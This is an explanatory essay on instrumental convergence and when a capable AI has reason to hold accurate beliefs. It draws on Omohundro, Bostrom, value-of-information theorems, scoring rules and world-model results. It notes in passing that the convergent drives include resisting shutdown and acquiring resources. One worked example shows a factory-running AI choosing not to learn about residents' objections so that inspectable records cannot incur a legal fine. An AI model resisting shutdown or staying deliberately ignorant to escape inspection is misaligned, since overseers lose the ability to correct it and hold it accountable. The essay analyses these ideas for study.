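# What instrumental convergence implies about the accuracy of an AI's beliefs, and where it permits blind spots

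## What does the instrumental convergence argument say about an AI's knowledge?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. For example, a woman who wants to see the sea and a man who wants to visit his aunt may both need a train ticket, and someone who knew nothing of either wish could still guess that they would go to the station. Nobody can say what final goals a far more capable AI would have. Writers on AI safety care about the thesis because, if it is true, they could still predict some of that AI's behaviour.

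Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, wrote the pioneering papers on instrumental convergence in 2008. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its name and its usual wording in 2012. Their lists of instrumental goals include familiar, alarming ones, such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, but also improvements to the agent's own mind. They argued that an AI has a reason to seek sound reasoning and good information because these will help it achieve whatever it is after. Neither man quite concluded that a sufficiently advanced AI would end up right about everything, for reasons that are clear from the details of their arguments.

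### Choosing by expected utility

Both arguments start from the economist's picture of rational choice, in which an agent has a utility function and credences. The utility function gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. A credence is the probability the agent gives to a claim. The agent's credences about the results of its actions come from its world model, which is whatever in the agent lets it predict those results. In a neural network, the world model may be part of the same machinery that picks the action, rather than a separate store of facts that an engineer could read.

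To choose, the agent takes each available action *a*, multiplies the utility *U* of every outcome *o* by its credence that *a* would lead to *o*, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest sum. Omohundro's recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Suppose a win has utility 1 and any other result has utility 0. The robot expects to win with probability 0.6 after a quiet move and 0.7 after a sacrifice, so it plays the sacrifice. If it is right about the quiet move but the sacrifice actually wins only 40% of the time, its choice lowers its chance of winning by 0.2. The basic argument for accuracy is that an agent with a sound goal and correct arithmetic can still choose the worse action because of one inaccurate credence.

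### Omohundro: paying for nothing

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. These include an AI's drives to model its own workings, to improve them, and to act more and more like the rational agent of economics.

The reasoning behind that last one is clearest in a ten-minute lecture from the same year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of economics. On his reading, an agent must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, with credences that it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), or else it can be exploited. An agent is exploited when it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return.

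His illustration is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Memphis, it drives to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. It has used up time and fuel to end where it began, even though it preferred each city to the one it had just left. A rival who noticed could charge a small fee for each leg until the agent ran out of money, so philosophers call this a money pump.

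The equivalent for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts willingly but that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. These add up to 1.2, but the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. The agent values a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains at 60 cents, and it values a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry at the same amount. If a bookmaker offers each ticket for 59 cents, the agent will buy both, since each is priced below what the agent thinks it is worth. The agent pays $1.18 and collects one dollar, so it loses 18 cents whether or not it rains.

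These arguments support coherence, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. The agent driving in circles has inconsistent preferences, but its beliefs about geography may be perfectly accurate. The agent with the rain tickets could become coherent by assigning probabilities of 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to a dry day, which add up to 1, even if it lives in the Atacama Desert, where rain is very rare. A bettor who knew the local climate would probably win all its money, but no combination of bets would guarantee him a profit. So an agent can pass every test of this kind and still be badly wrong about the world. An agent that keeps updating on evidence by Bayes' rule will usually move towards the truth, but only on matters about which it receives evidence.

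Omohundro also gives more direct reasons to expect knowledge. He argued that almost all systems will protect their measurement of utility from corruption, which for the robot would mean keeping a true count of the games it has won. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined the robot seeking money for chess books and tutors, and AI systems in general getting information by trade, spying, break-ins or better sensors. Each argument gives an AI a reason to be accurate about particular things, but not about everything.

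Markets and evolution tend to remove irrational behaviour over time because competitors can exploit it, but they only remove the faults that some competitor is currently exploiting. A trader could hold an absurd belief about the moons of Jupiter for a whole career without losing money. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI, by contrast, can examine its own structure and consider every possible vulnerability, including those that no rival has found. It then has an incentive to remove them all, and the limit of that process is the rational agent of economic theory.

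This argument includes a proviso, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", which Omohundro had expanded by 2013. He still treated any irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement, but his ideal was optimal behaviour for the system's level of resources. He also proposed a "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources so that a small increase would add the same expected utility in any subsystem. If an increase would add more in one subsystem than in the others, the system gains by shifting resources there. He applied this principle to the storage a system gives its memories, the words it gives its concepts and the effort it puts into mathematical theorems.

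By this reasoning, the chess robot would store another gigabyte of endgame tables if that won more games than a gigabyte of anything else. It would store very little about openings that nobody plays, and nothing about the birthplaces of grandmasters, because even the first byte would be more useful elsewhere. So the author who expects the most pressure towards rationality also gives a reason for an AI to leave things out.

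### Bostrom: knowledge where it pays

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis more cautiously. Some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that we would not normally say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing may serve many of their goals.

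Even in this form, the thesis combines a claim about usefulness with a claim about behaviour, and the first can be true while the second is false. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which follows an analysis by Dmitri Gallow, separates the claim that power would serve a relevant range of possible goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue such things. The same distinction applies to knowledge, which can be useful to nearly every agent even if an agent sometimes pursues something more useful instead.

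In his section on cognitive enhancement, Bostrom argues that improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, so many types of agent will seek them. For similar reasons, he says, agents will tend to value "many kinds of information". He then spends more space qualifying these claims than making them.

Bostrom begins with the Dutch book argument. He grants that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose credences break the rules of probability, but says this gives no strong general reason to remove every incoherence. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that adopts a policy of not betting, stands to lose little. The agent with the rain tickets, for example, can protect itself from that bookmaker by not buying any more. An agent may even benefit from leaving some incoherence in place, since correcting credences takes mental effort.

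Nobody can stop betting altogether, as a defender of Omohundro could point out, because even leaving the umbrella at home is a bet on the weather. An agent with foolish credences about rain will get wet. But the weather isn't chosen to exploit an agent's inconsistencies, whereas the bookmaker turned a small incoherence into a certain loss by looking for inconsistencies and pricing bets to exploit them.

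Bostrom's other qualifications concern knowledge itself. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Some agents might have final goals that involve not knowing certain facts, and others might face strategic or social incentives to stay ignorant. Bostrom notes in a footnote that information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has zero value for it, at least in the standard formal models. He treats as a special case an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which would value cognitive enhancement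 very highly.

Earlier in the same paper, Bostrom defines "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, so a superintelligent agent is a good predictor by definition. But he notes that such an agent could still lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the thesis to a much wider public and kept its qualifications. A commentary on the chapter at the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, highlights both the Dutch-book qualification and the point that an agent might leave some of its thinking to others. The book's wording stays close to the article's, with one claim slightly softened. In the article, Bostrom wrote that agents who expect no bookmaker do not lose much by their incoherent beliefs; in the book, he wrote that they do not *necessarily* lose much.

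Omohundro and Bostrom differ mainly over the default. Omohundro expects pressure towards rationality everywhere, so that a self-improving system removes a fault unless the repair uses too many resources, whereas Bostrom expects the pressure only where improvement brings a net benefit. They would agree about an obvious and harmful fault, but they disagree about faults that aren't currently harming the agent. Suppose an incoherence would lose an agent 1,000 units of utility if a clever bookmaker turned up, and the chance of this is one in a million per year. The expected loss is a thousandth of a unit a year. If the repair uses up one unit, the agent needs a thousand years to make up that loss.

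Omohundro's version has some support, since a repair takes effort once and helps for the rest of the system's life, and a powerful system might manage it for far less than one unit. But an AI could find any number of such candidates for repair, and even looking for them takes effort. Bostrom's version seems stronger because it needs only the ordinary weighing of effort against benefit, while Omohundro's reaches a broader conclusion by assuming that inspection and repair take little effort. In both versions, the agent relies on its own estimate of the chance of meeting the bookmaker, and if that estimate is wrong, it will leave the wrong faults in place.

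### Ignorance, coarse models and false beliefs

A blind spot is a domain in which an otherwise capable agent lacks knowledge, has only coarse beliefs, or is mistaken. The convergence argument applies differently to each of these conditions.

The chess robot may not know which opening tomorrow's opponent prefers. It spreads its credence over several openings, so it can tell that it lacks information, estimate what the answer would be worth, and buy a collection of the opponent's old games. The convergence argument is most convincing in this kind of case, though the robot still won't spend more resources on an answer than it is worth. Ignorance about a question the robot has never framed is harder to detect, because there is no spread of credences to notice.

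A coarse model treats different situations as the same. The robot might sort its opponents into strong and weak and record nothing else about them. This model omits detail, but it need not contain a false belief, since every opponent may be in the right group. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, the robot should use such a model wherever finer sorting would win too few extra games to justify the resources. So an AI with a crude model of some part of the world may be doing what the convergence argument predicts.

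Suppose instead that the robot is certain a particular endgame is a draw, when White can force a win. The belief may be consistent with everything else the robot believes, in which case no Dutch book would reveal the error. If the endgame comes up often, the robot gets worse results and so has a strong instrumental reason to correct the belief. But it may not recognise that reason, because a false belief held with certainty seems to it like knowledge, and it sees nothing to gain by checking. Bostrom held that, other things being equal, agents become likelier to recognise their instrumental reasons as they become more intelligent. That is plausible for errors that leave evidence, as when an opponent plays on and wins. If the endgame never comes up, the belief does no harm and may never be corrected.

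Even if almost any goal gives a powerful AI a reason to be accurate, that leaves open what it needs to be accurate about. A chess-playing robot needs to know the rules of chess but has no use for the birthplaces of grandmasters. Most of what people would like a powerful AI to be right about falls between those two examples, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom specified which of it the AI would have reason to get right.

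## When is a more accurate belief worth nothing to an agent?

A more accurate belief is worth nothing to an agent that would make the same choice without it. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. In the standard model, a fact has value only if it is decision-relevant, meaning that learning it could change which action best serves the agent's goal.

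### A choice between two sites

Suppose an AI runs a manufacturing company and its only final goal is output. It must build a factory either by a river, where the factory would produce 80 units, or on a hill, where it would produce 70. People live near the river, and the AI doesn't know whether they object to a factory there. If their objections wouldn't affect output, the AI will build by the river either way, so knowing whether they object is worth nothing to it.

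Now suppose that residents who object can close the riverside site, which then yields nothing. The AI has a well-founded credence of 0.5 that they will object, because residents objected in half of all similar towns. Building by the river has an expected yield of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40, so the AI builds on the hill and gets 70. If it could first find out whether the residents object, it would build on the hill if they do and by the river if they don't, for an expected yield of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 75. Finding out is worth 5 units, so the AI will inquire if doing so reduces the yield by 3 units, but not if it reduces the yield by 6.

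In this version, the residents' feelings are worth knowing to the AI only because the residents can now affect output. The AI cares no more about them than it did before.

The AI also doesn't need a very accurate credence to choose well. If its credence in an objection is *p*, it expects 80 × (1 − *p*) units from the river, which is more than the hill's 70 only when *p* is below 0.125. Any credence above 0.125 leads it to choose the hill, so if the accurate credence is 0.5, believing 0.9 makes no difference. An error of the same size in the other direction, to 0.1, makes it choose the river and lose 30 units on average.

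| Credence that residents object | Site chosen | Expected yield, if the true chance is 0.5 | Most the agent would pay to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | River | 40 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Hill | 70 | 5 |
| 0.9 | Hill | 70 | 1 |

The credence of 0.9 is harmless unless the AI can investigate at a price between 1 and 5. Suppose a survey would settle the matter for 3 units. With a credence of 0.5, the AI buys the survey and expects 72 after paying for it. With a credence of 0.9, it thinks the answer is worth only 1, so it declines and stays at 70. With a credence of 0.1, it would also buy the survey and end up with 72 on average, even though without the survey it would have made the worst choice of the three. Its credence is close to 0.125, where the best choice changes, and information seems most valuable to an agent near such a point. The AI at 0.9 is further from that point, so it has less reason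 to check and doesn't correct its error.

### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The calculation for the factory follows a general formula:

Value of information = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*)

Here *e* is an answer the agent might get, EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of action *a* after the agent learns *e*, and "max" picks out the best available action. The first part is the agent's expected utility if it learns the answer before choosing, and the second is its expected utility if it chooses now.

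In the standard model this difference is never negative. An agent that waits can choose a different action for each possible answer, or ignore the answer and take the action it would have taken anyway, so it can't do worse in expectation than an agent that chooses now. The difference is zero when one action is best whatever the answer is.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the best-known proof in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the puzzle Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence. A horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything people know about the race. Each figure is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that a bettor who uses the extra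 evidence expects to do at least as well as by ignoring it, provided the evidence is free.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of this result in the 1920s, in a note that appeared long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

Good also considered evidence that an agent already has. According to Torsell, he treated looking something up in one's own records as another observation, which the theorem justifies when the lookup takes negligible resources. This matters for an AI with a lot of stored data. The company's AI might have ten thousand letters from residents on file and still not know how they feel, because it hasn't used the computing time needed to read them.

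### Accuracy across many decisions

The factory example involves a single decision. An agent with a long future will use the same credence in many decisions, some of which it can't foresee, so it might seem to have a reason to be as accurate as possible about everything. The statistician Mark Schervish proved a result that lets us check whether it does.

A scoring rule grades a credence once the truth is known. The Brier score, for instance, is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. A scoring rule is *proper* if agents never expect another credence to get a lower penalty than their own. It is *strictly proper* if they expect every other credence to get a higher penalty. The Brier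 score is strictly proper, so a forecaster who wants a low penalty should report exactly what she believes.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) shows how to compare forecasters under all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) illustrates the connection between scoring rules and choices with a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. Given what she stands to lose by getting wet or by carrying it for nothing, she should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5, so it makes no difference to her choice whether that credence is 0.5 or 0.9.

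The factory decision has the same form. Building on the hill wastes 10 units if the residents don't object, since the river would have yielded 80, and building by the river wastes 70 if they do. The two possible losses add up to 80, which is the size of the stakes, and 10/80 gives the threshold of 0.125. This single decision works as a scoring rule for the AI's credence that the residents will object. A credence above the threshold gets a penalty of 10 if they don't object and 0 if they do. A credence at or below it gets a penalty of 70 if they object and 0 if they don't. The rule is proper, but it isn't strictly proper, because credences of 0.5 and 0.9 always get the same penalty.

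To cover many decisions, give each possible threshold *q* a weight *m*(*q*). The weight combines how likely the agent is to face a decision with that threshold and how high it expects the stakes to be. The total penalty for a credence *x* is then:

- if the claim is true, ∫ (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) d*q*, taken over thresholds from *x* to 1
- if the claim is false, ∫ *q* *m*(*q*) d*q*, taken over thresholds from 0 to *x*

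The agent loses in decisions whose thresholds are above its credence when the claim is true, and in those whose thresholds are below its credence when the claim is false. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of such yes-or-no decisions. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof under some restrictive assumptions, and notes that the mathematics is equivalent to that of loss functions in machine learning. Weighting every threshold equally produces the Brier score. Extra weight near 0 and 1 can produce the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily.

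An error therefore causes an expected loss only if a threshold with some weight lies between the agent's credence and the well-founded credence, *p*. Each threshold *q* in that gap adds |*q* − *p*| × *m*(*q*) to the expected loss. In the factory example, the only threshold with any weight is 0.125, and its weight is 80. If *p* is 0.5, an agent with a credence of 0.9 has no expected loss, because 0.125 is not between the two. An agent with a credence of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.375 × 80 = 30, as before.

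The error was harmless only because the AI used the belief for one decision, and a second decision can make it harmful. Suppose the company also owns a quarry on the far side of town, and residents who object to the factory will block the quarry's road as well. A blockade would cost 50 units and a bypass costs 35, so the bypass is worth building only if the credence in an objection is above 0.7. The accurate credence is 0.5, but the AI's is 0.9, so it builds the bypass and loses (0.7 − 0.5) × 50 = 10 units on average.

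In practice, how much accuracy matters varies enormously from one claim to another. Levinstein observes that a homeowner with a credence of 0.01 that the house will burn down should buy a different amount of insurance than one with a credence of 0.0001, but that credences of one in a million and one in ten million are practically the same. He also notes that people are much more likely to face a decision that depends on whether it rains than one that depends on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

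The weights also affect which evidence an agent prefers. Levinstein imagines a baseball fan, Alice, with a credence of 0.5 that her team won. She can either find out who pitched, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the result. She should ask about the pitcher if she weights all thresholds equally, but take the 20% chance if she gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. So two agents with identical credences could both reason faultlessly and still learn different things because they expect to face different decisions.

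Schervish's result implies that if an agent sees some chance, however remote, of facing a decision at any threshold, then its scoring rule is strictly proper and every error lowers its expected utility. An AI that expects to exist for a long time could hardly rule any decision out, so the result gives some support to the view that a capable AI would be accurate about everything. But the expected loss from an error may be extremely small. If there is one chance in a trillion that a decision will depend on the amount of sand in the Sahara, counting the sand is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the value of the resources used to count it.

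### Paying for attention

Good's theorem is about free information, and most information isn't free. Bostrom's qualifications about time, storage and processing already allow for this, and economists and philosophers have modelled it. In *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, Heesen (2014) analysed a simple model of evidence-gathering and found that it can be rational to treat a question as settled after collecting very little evidence. A rational agent therefore won't necessarily keep updating until it reaches the truth.

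The economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory called rational inattention, in which agents have a limited capacity to take in information. A central banker can look up thousands of prices for free but can't absorb them all. Sims measured this information in bits, by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. The agent chooses what to attend to, and how closely, to improve its decisions as much as possible for the attention it uses.

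This can leave the agent with partial knowledge, even about things that matter to it. Suppose the company's AI gives up 6 units of value for each bit it learns. Learning for certain whether the residents object takes one bit, and the answer is worth only 5 units, so the AI won't seek it. But it might do better with a quick look at the local newspaper. If the residents don't object, the newspaper makes that clear half the time. In all other cases, including whenever they do object, it contains nothing useful.

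A quarter of the time, the AI learns that the river is safe and gains 10 units by building there, so the quick look is worth 2.5 units on average. The look provides about 0.31 bits, which takes about 1.9 units to get, so the net gain is about 0.6. The other three-quarters of the time, the AI ends up with a credence of 2/3 that the residents object, builds on the hill and investigates no further. That credence is correct given what the AI has read, but the AI still doesn't know whether the residents object, which it had a real reason to care about.

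A more powerful AI might use far less than 6 units to learn each bit. If each bit took only 1 unit, the AI in this example would do better to learn the full answer, and many facts that take too much effort for people to bother with would become worth learning. But facts that can't change any of the agent's choices would still be worth nothing to it. In the version where the residents can't close the site, the AI wouldn't give up even a thousandth of a unit to learn how they feel.

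### When an agent would pay not to know

Knowledge sometimes has negative value, meaning that an agent would give something up to avoid it. Bostrom points out that the standard model assumes that agents don't value knowledge for its own sake and can't see into one another's minds. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the theorem assumes that looking doesn't change what the agent looks at. In his example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses up the match.

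Gathering information can also change how others behave. Ignoring the residents, suppose a rival company wants the riverside site too. A company that builds there alone gets 80 units, a company that builds on the hill gets 70, and if both build by the river they get 10 each. If the rival knows that the AI has already sent its builders to the river and will hear no further news, the rival does best to build on the hill, and the AI gets 80. If the rival knows that the AI will hear about its plans and can still change course, it can start building by the river first. The AI then does best to build on the hill and get 70. Being able to learn the rival's plans leaves the AI 10 units worse off, because it can no longer commit itself to the river by staying ignorant.

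A more accurate belief can also leave an AI worse off when other people can read its records. Suppose that residents who object can't close the riverside site but can slow it down, which cuts its yield from 80 to 72. The river is then the better choice whether or not they object, with an expected yield of 76. Suppose also that the law fines a company 20 units if its records show that it knew about the objections when it built. An AI that asks the residents and learns that they object will choose the hill, which yields 70, because the river would leave it with 52 after the fine. Its expected yield if it asks is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75, which is 1 less than if it doesn't ask. Companies already have incentives like this to avoid finding out, and so would an AI whose records other people can inspect.

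An agent can also have a final goal of not knowing something. The company's owners might want their AI to respect people's privacy, and so build it to count any knowledge of the residents' private opinions as a loss of 20 units. In the original example, that knowledge would improve the factory's expected yield by 5 units, so having it would leave the AI 15 units worse off.

None of these agents needs a false belief. The AI that avoids asking the residents can keep its well-founded credence of 0.5. It has a reason to stay ignorant, but deceiving itself into thinking that nobody objects would be a further step, and risky if it later had to decide about the quarry road.

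A few agents would refuse free information even with no rival, court or privacy rule involved. Skyrms describes one in a version of Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box that contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theorists rate an action by how good the news would be that they had performed it, so they take only the closed box. If such a player could look inside it for free before choosing, he would then take both boxes, because whatever he saw, taking both would get him $1,000 more. But taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so he would rather not look.

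Good's theorem also fails for some agents that depart from the standard model in other ways. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise credences, such as "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6", under the plausible decision theories for such agents. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* describes situations in which the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the likely gain from looking. The theorem rules this out for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, so the agents in those situations must handle risk differently. Nobody knows how closely a future AI would fit the standard model. But these exceptions are a weak basis for predicting widespread ignorance, because most facts don't involve a predictor or a rival, and learning them usually does an agent no harm.

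### Should anyone believe useless truths?

Some philosophers hold that believing rationally is just taking good means to one's goals, a view called instrumentalism about epistemic rationality ("epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief). Thomas Kelly argued against this view in his 2003 paper *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, and his main objection concerns facts that have no value of information.

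Suppose a woman with no interest in chess reads in a reliable newspaper that the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca came from Havana. Nothing she wants depends on this, and she has no wish to hold true beliefs about chess players. She still has good reason to believe it, and she would be irrational to conclude that he came from Oslo. Similarly, someone who overhears the ending of a film he had hoped to enjoy without knowing it has excellent evidence for what he heard, even though believing it defeats one of his goals. Kelly concluded that evidence gives people reasons for belief that don't depend on what they want.

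Stephen Stich argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that most people wouldn't value true belief for its own sake once they understood what it involved, and that ways of thinking should be judged by how well they produce whatever people do value. He also doubted that truth was always the best means to those ends. In one of his examples, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at a certain time, catches it and dies when it crashes. A false belief about the departure time would have saved his life. The example is compatible with Good's theorem, which concerns what an agent can expect before it knows the outcome. The man couldn't have known that the plane would crash, so learning the right time was a good idea on the evidence he had.

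Instrumentalists have several replies to Kelly. Some say that people do have a general goal of believing the truth, including the truth about Capablanca. Kelly finds this implausible, since people have no such goal on many subjects. A better reply is that nobody can tell in advance which truths will be useful, so following the evidence everywhere is a good policy even if many of the resulting beliefs are useless. This is close to the instrumental convergence argument and has the same weakness, because the policy is only worth having where it takes little effort. Others say the reasons to follow the evidence come from the aims of the groups that people belong to. The woman may not care where Capablanca came from, but a community in which people believe what the evidence supports is useful to its members. Kelly's *Online Papers* lists a later article defending his objection against criticisms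 by the philosopher Adam Leite.

We can predict what an AI will do without settling who is right. Kelly objects that instrumentalism is wrong about what people *ought* to believe, because it gives them no reason to believe useless truths. But a theory that is wrong about what an agent ought to do can still accurately predict what it will do. For example, a ruthless trader may follow the rule "Keep your promises only when it pays", even though it is a poor moral rule.

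The convergence argument gives an AI only instrumental reasons to be accurate. Kelly holds that there are other reasons for belief, but the argument doesn't show that an AI would respond to them. Instrumentalists hold that there are no others, so an AI has a reason to learn a fact only if learning it, or following a general policy that includes learning it, serves one of its goals. On either view, an AI that cares only about the factory's output could leave the residents' feelings out of its picture of the world whenever those feelings couldn't affect the factory.

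This prediction is more convincing about which facts an AI would look for than about what it would believe once it had seen the evidence. Sorting useful facts from useless ones also takes effort, so an AI that reads the newspaper for steel prices might find it easier to believe everything on the page than to ignore the item about Capablanca.

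## How much of its world must a capable agent model?

An agent's success is evidence about its world model. If a robot reliably gets to whatever room its owners name, it has presumably learned something about the layout of the building. Several researchers have tried to prove that every sufficiently capable agent must have learned something about its world. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that an AI has reasons to hold accurate beliefs, but an AI could fail to notice those reasons. A theorem might support the stronger claim that an agent with a poor enough world model can't be capable at all.

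The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal one by reacting directly to what it senses.

### The good regulator theorem

Two decades before Brooks, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seemed to rule out his view. They worked on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The title of their 1970 paper states the theorem, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

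Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than their paper's title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the proof relies on several strong assumptions. From these, Conant and Ashby proved only that a regulator that makes the system as predictable as possible must always respond to the same situation in the same way. They then counted the regulator's rule for responding as a model of the system.

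Suppose a lock-keeper wants to keep the water in a canal at one level, and it stays there as long as the gate is shut. The best rule is to keep the gate shut whatever the river does. This rule counts as a model of the river because it is fixed, but the lock-keeper can follow it without knowing anything about the river, and a brick wall would regulate the canal just as well.

The researcher John Wentworth later repaired the theorem by requiring more of the regulator. Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind also require more of their agent: it must be good at achieving many different goals, most of which take several steps.

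### Reading probabilities from choices

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how researchers use the term "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it in a narrow sense. Their environment has a limited number of states, and each action the agent can take in a state leads to each possible next state with some probability. For them, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities that are accurate to within some margin.

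They assume that the agent can always see which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, that the agent has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

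The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate, a measure of regret. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent performs this well, not that it has consistent preferences or updates by Bayes' rule.

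To see how results reveal a world model, suppose a robot in the company's factory keeps having to deal with a door that sticks. Each push opens the door with a probability of 0.3, and the door then swings shut. Someone who doesn't know this figure can discover it by setting the robot a goal and watching its first move. The robot succeeds if it does either of the following:

- turns left first, and then gets the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes
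- turns right first, and then gets the door open more than *k* times in ten pushes

Turning doesn't affect the door. The robot's first move commits it to one outcome or the other, so it should pick the more likely one.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
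| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best robot switches from right to left when *k* reaches 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3, which is exactly right here. The robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35, so the method is rough with only ten pushes. With a hundred pushes and a switch at 30, the range narrows to about 0.296–0.306.

Each of these goals sets a threshold, as the decisions in Schervish's result do. The robot should turn left if the door's probability of opening is below the threshold and right if it is above. Changing *k* moves the threshold, so the robot faces many of them, while the AI that chose between the river and the hill faced only one. The robot therefore can't be far wrong about that probability and still choose well every time.

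An imperfect robot may switch at a different point, which makes the estimate less precise. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can pick the less likely outcome only when that outcome is at least 90% as likely as the other. None of the choices in the table is that close, so the robot still switches at 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, it might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

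### How accurate must the model be?

Richens and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure works for every action in every state. The difference between the estimate and the true probability *P* is at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the robot has to make its first turn and then, for each push, reach and push the door and get a particular result. Fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101. If the robot has a failure rate of 0.1 at that depth, the bottom of the fraction is 100 × 0.9 = 90, which gives these limits:

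| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% |

The limit on error shrinks as the agent's goals get deeper, even if the agent is bad at achieving them. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible robot has a failure rate of 0.9. If its failure rate stays at 0.9 for goals of depth 901, its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) still determines probabilities near 0.5 to within 0.075.

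The results are much weaker for rare events. When the true probability is 0.01, the largest possible error is bigger than the probability, so the estimate can be zero. If the door opens on only one push in a hundred, there is a 60% chance that it won't open at all in fifty pushes. The best robot therefore turns left whatever *k* is, and so would a robot that thought the door was nailed shut. Fifty pushes give the observer fifty thresholds, but the lowest is about 0.014, which is above both 0.01 and 0.

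To estimate a probability of 0.01 to within a tenth of its value, the robot would need to be competent at goals of depth 22,000. For an event ten times rarer, the goals would have to be roughly ten times as deep. Richens and colleagues conclude that there can be unlikely events a capable agent doesn't have to learn about, unless it is perfect and has goals of unlimited depth.

Other goals could force the robot to learn about some rare events. Suppose it succeeds only if the door opens on the very next push. Pushing gives it a 1% chance, the best available, but it would have no reason to push if it thought the door was nailed shut. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent at every goal up to a certain depth, including this one, but their proof uses only the either-or goals about repeated attempts. Their limit may therefore understate what such an agent has to know. How much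 an agent with fewer goals must know about a rare event depends largely on whether success at any of those goals depends on that event.

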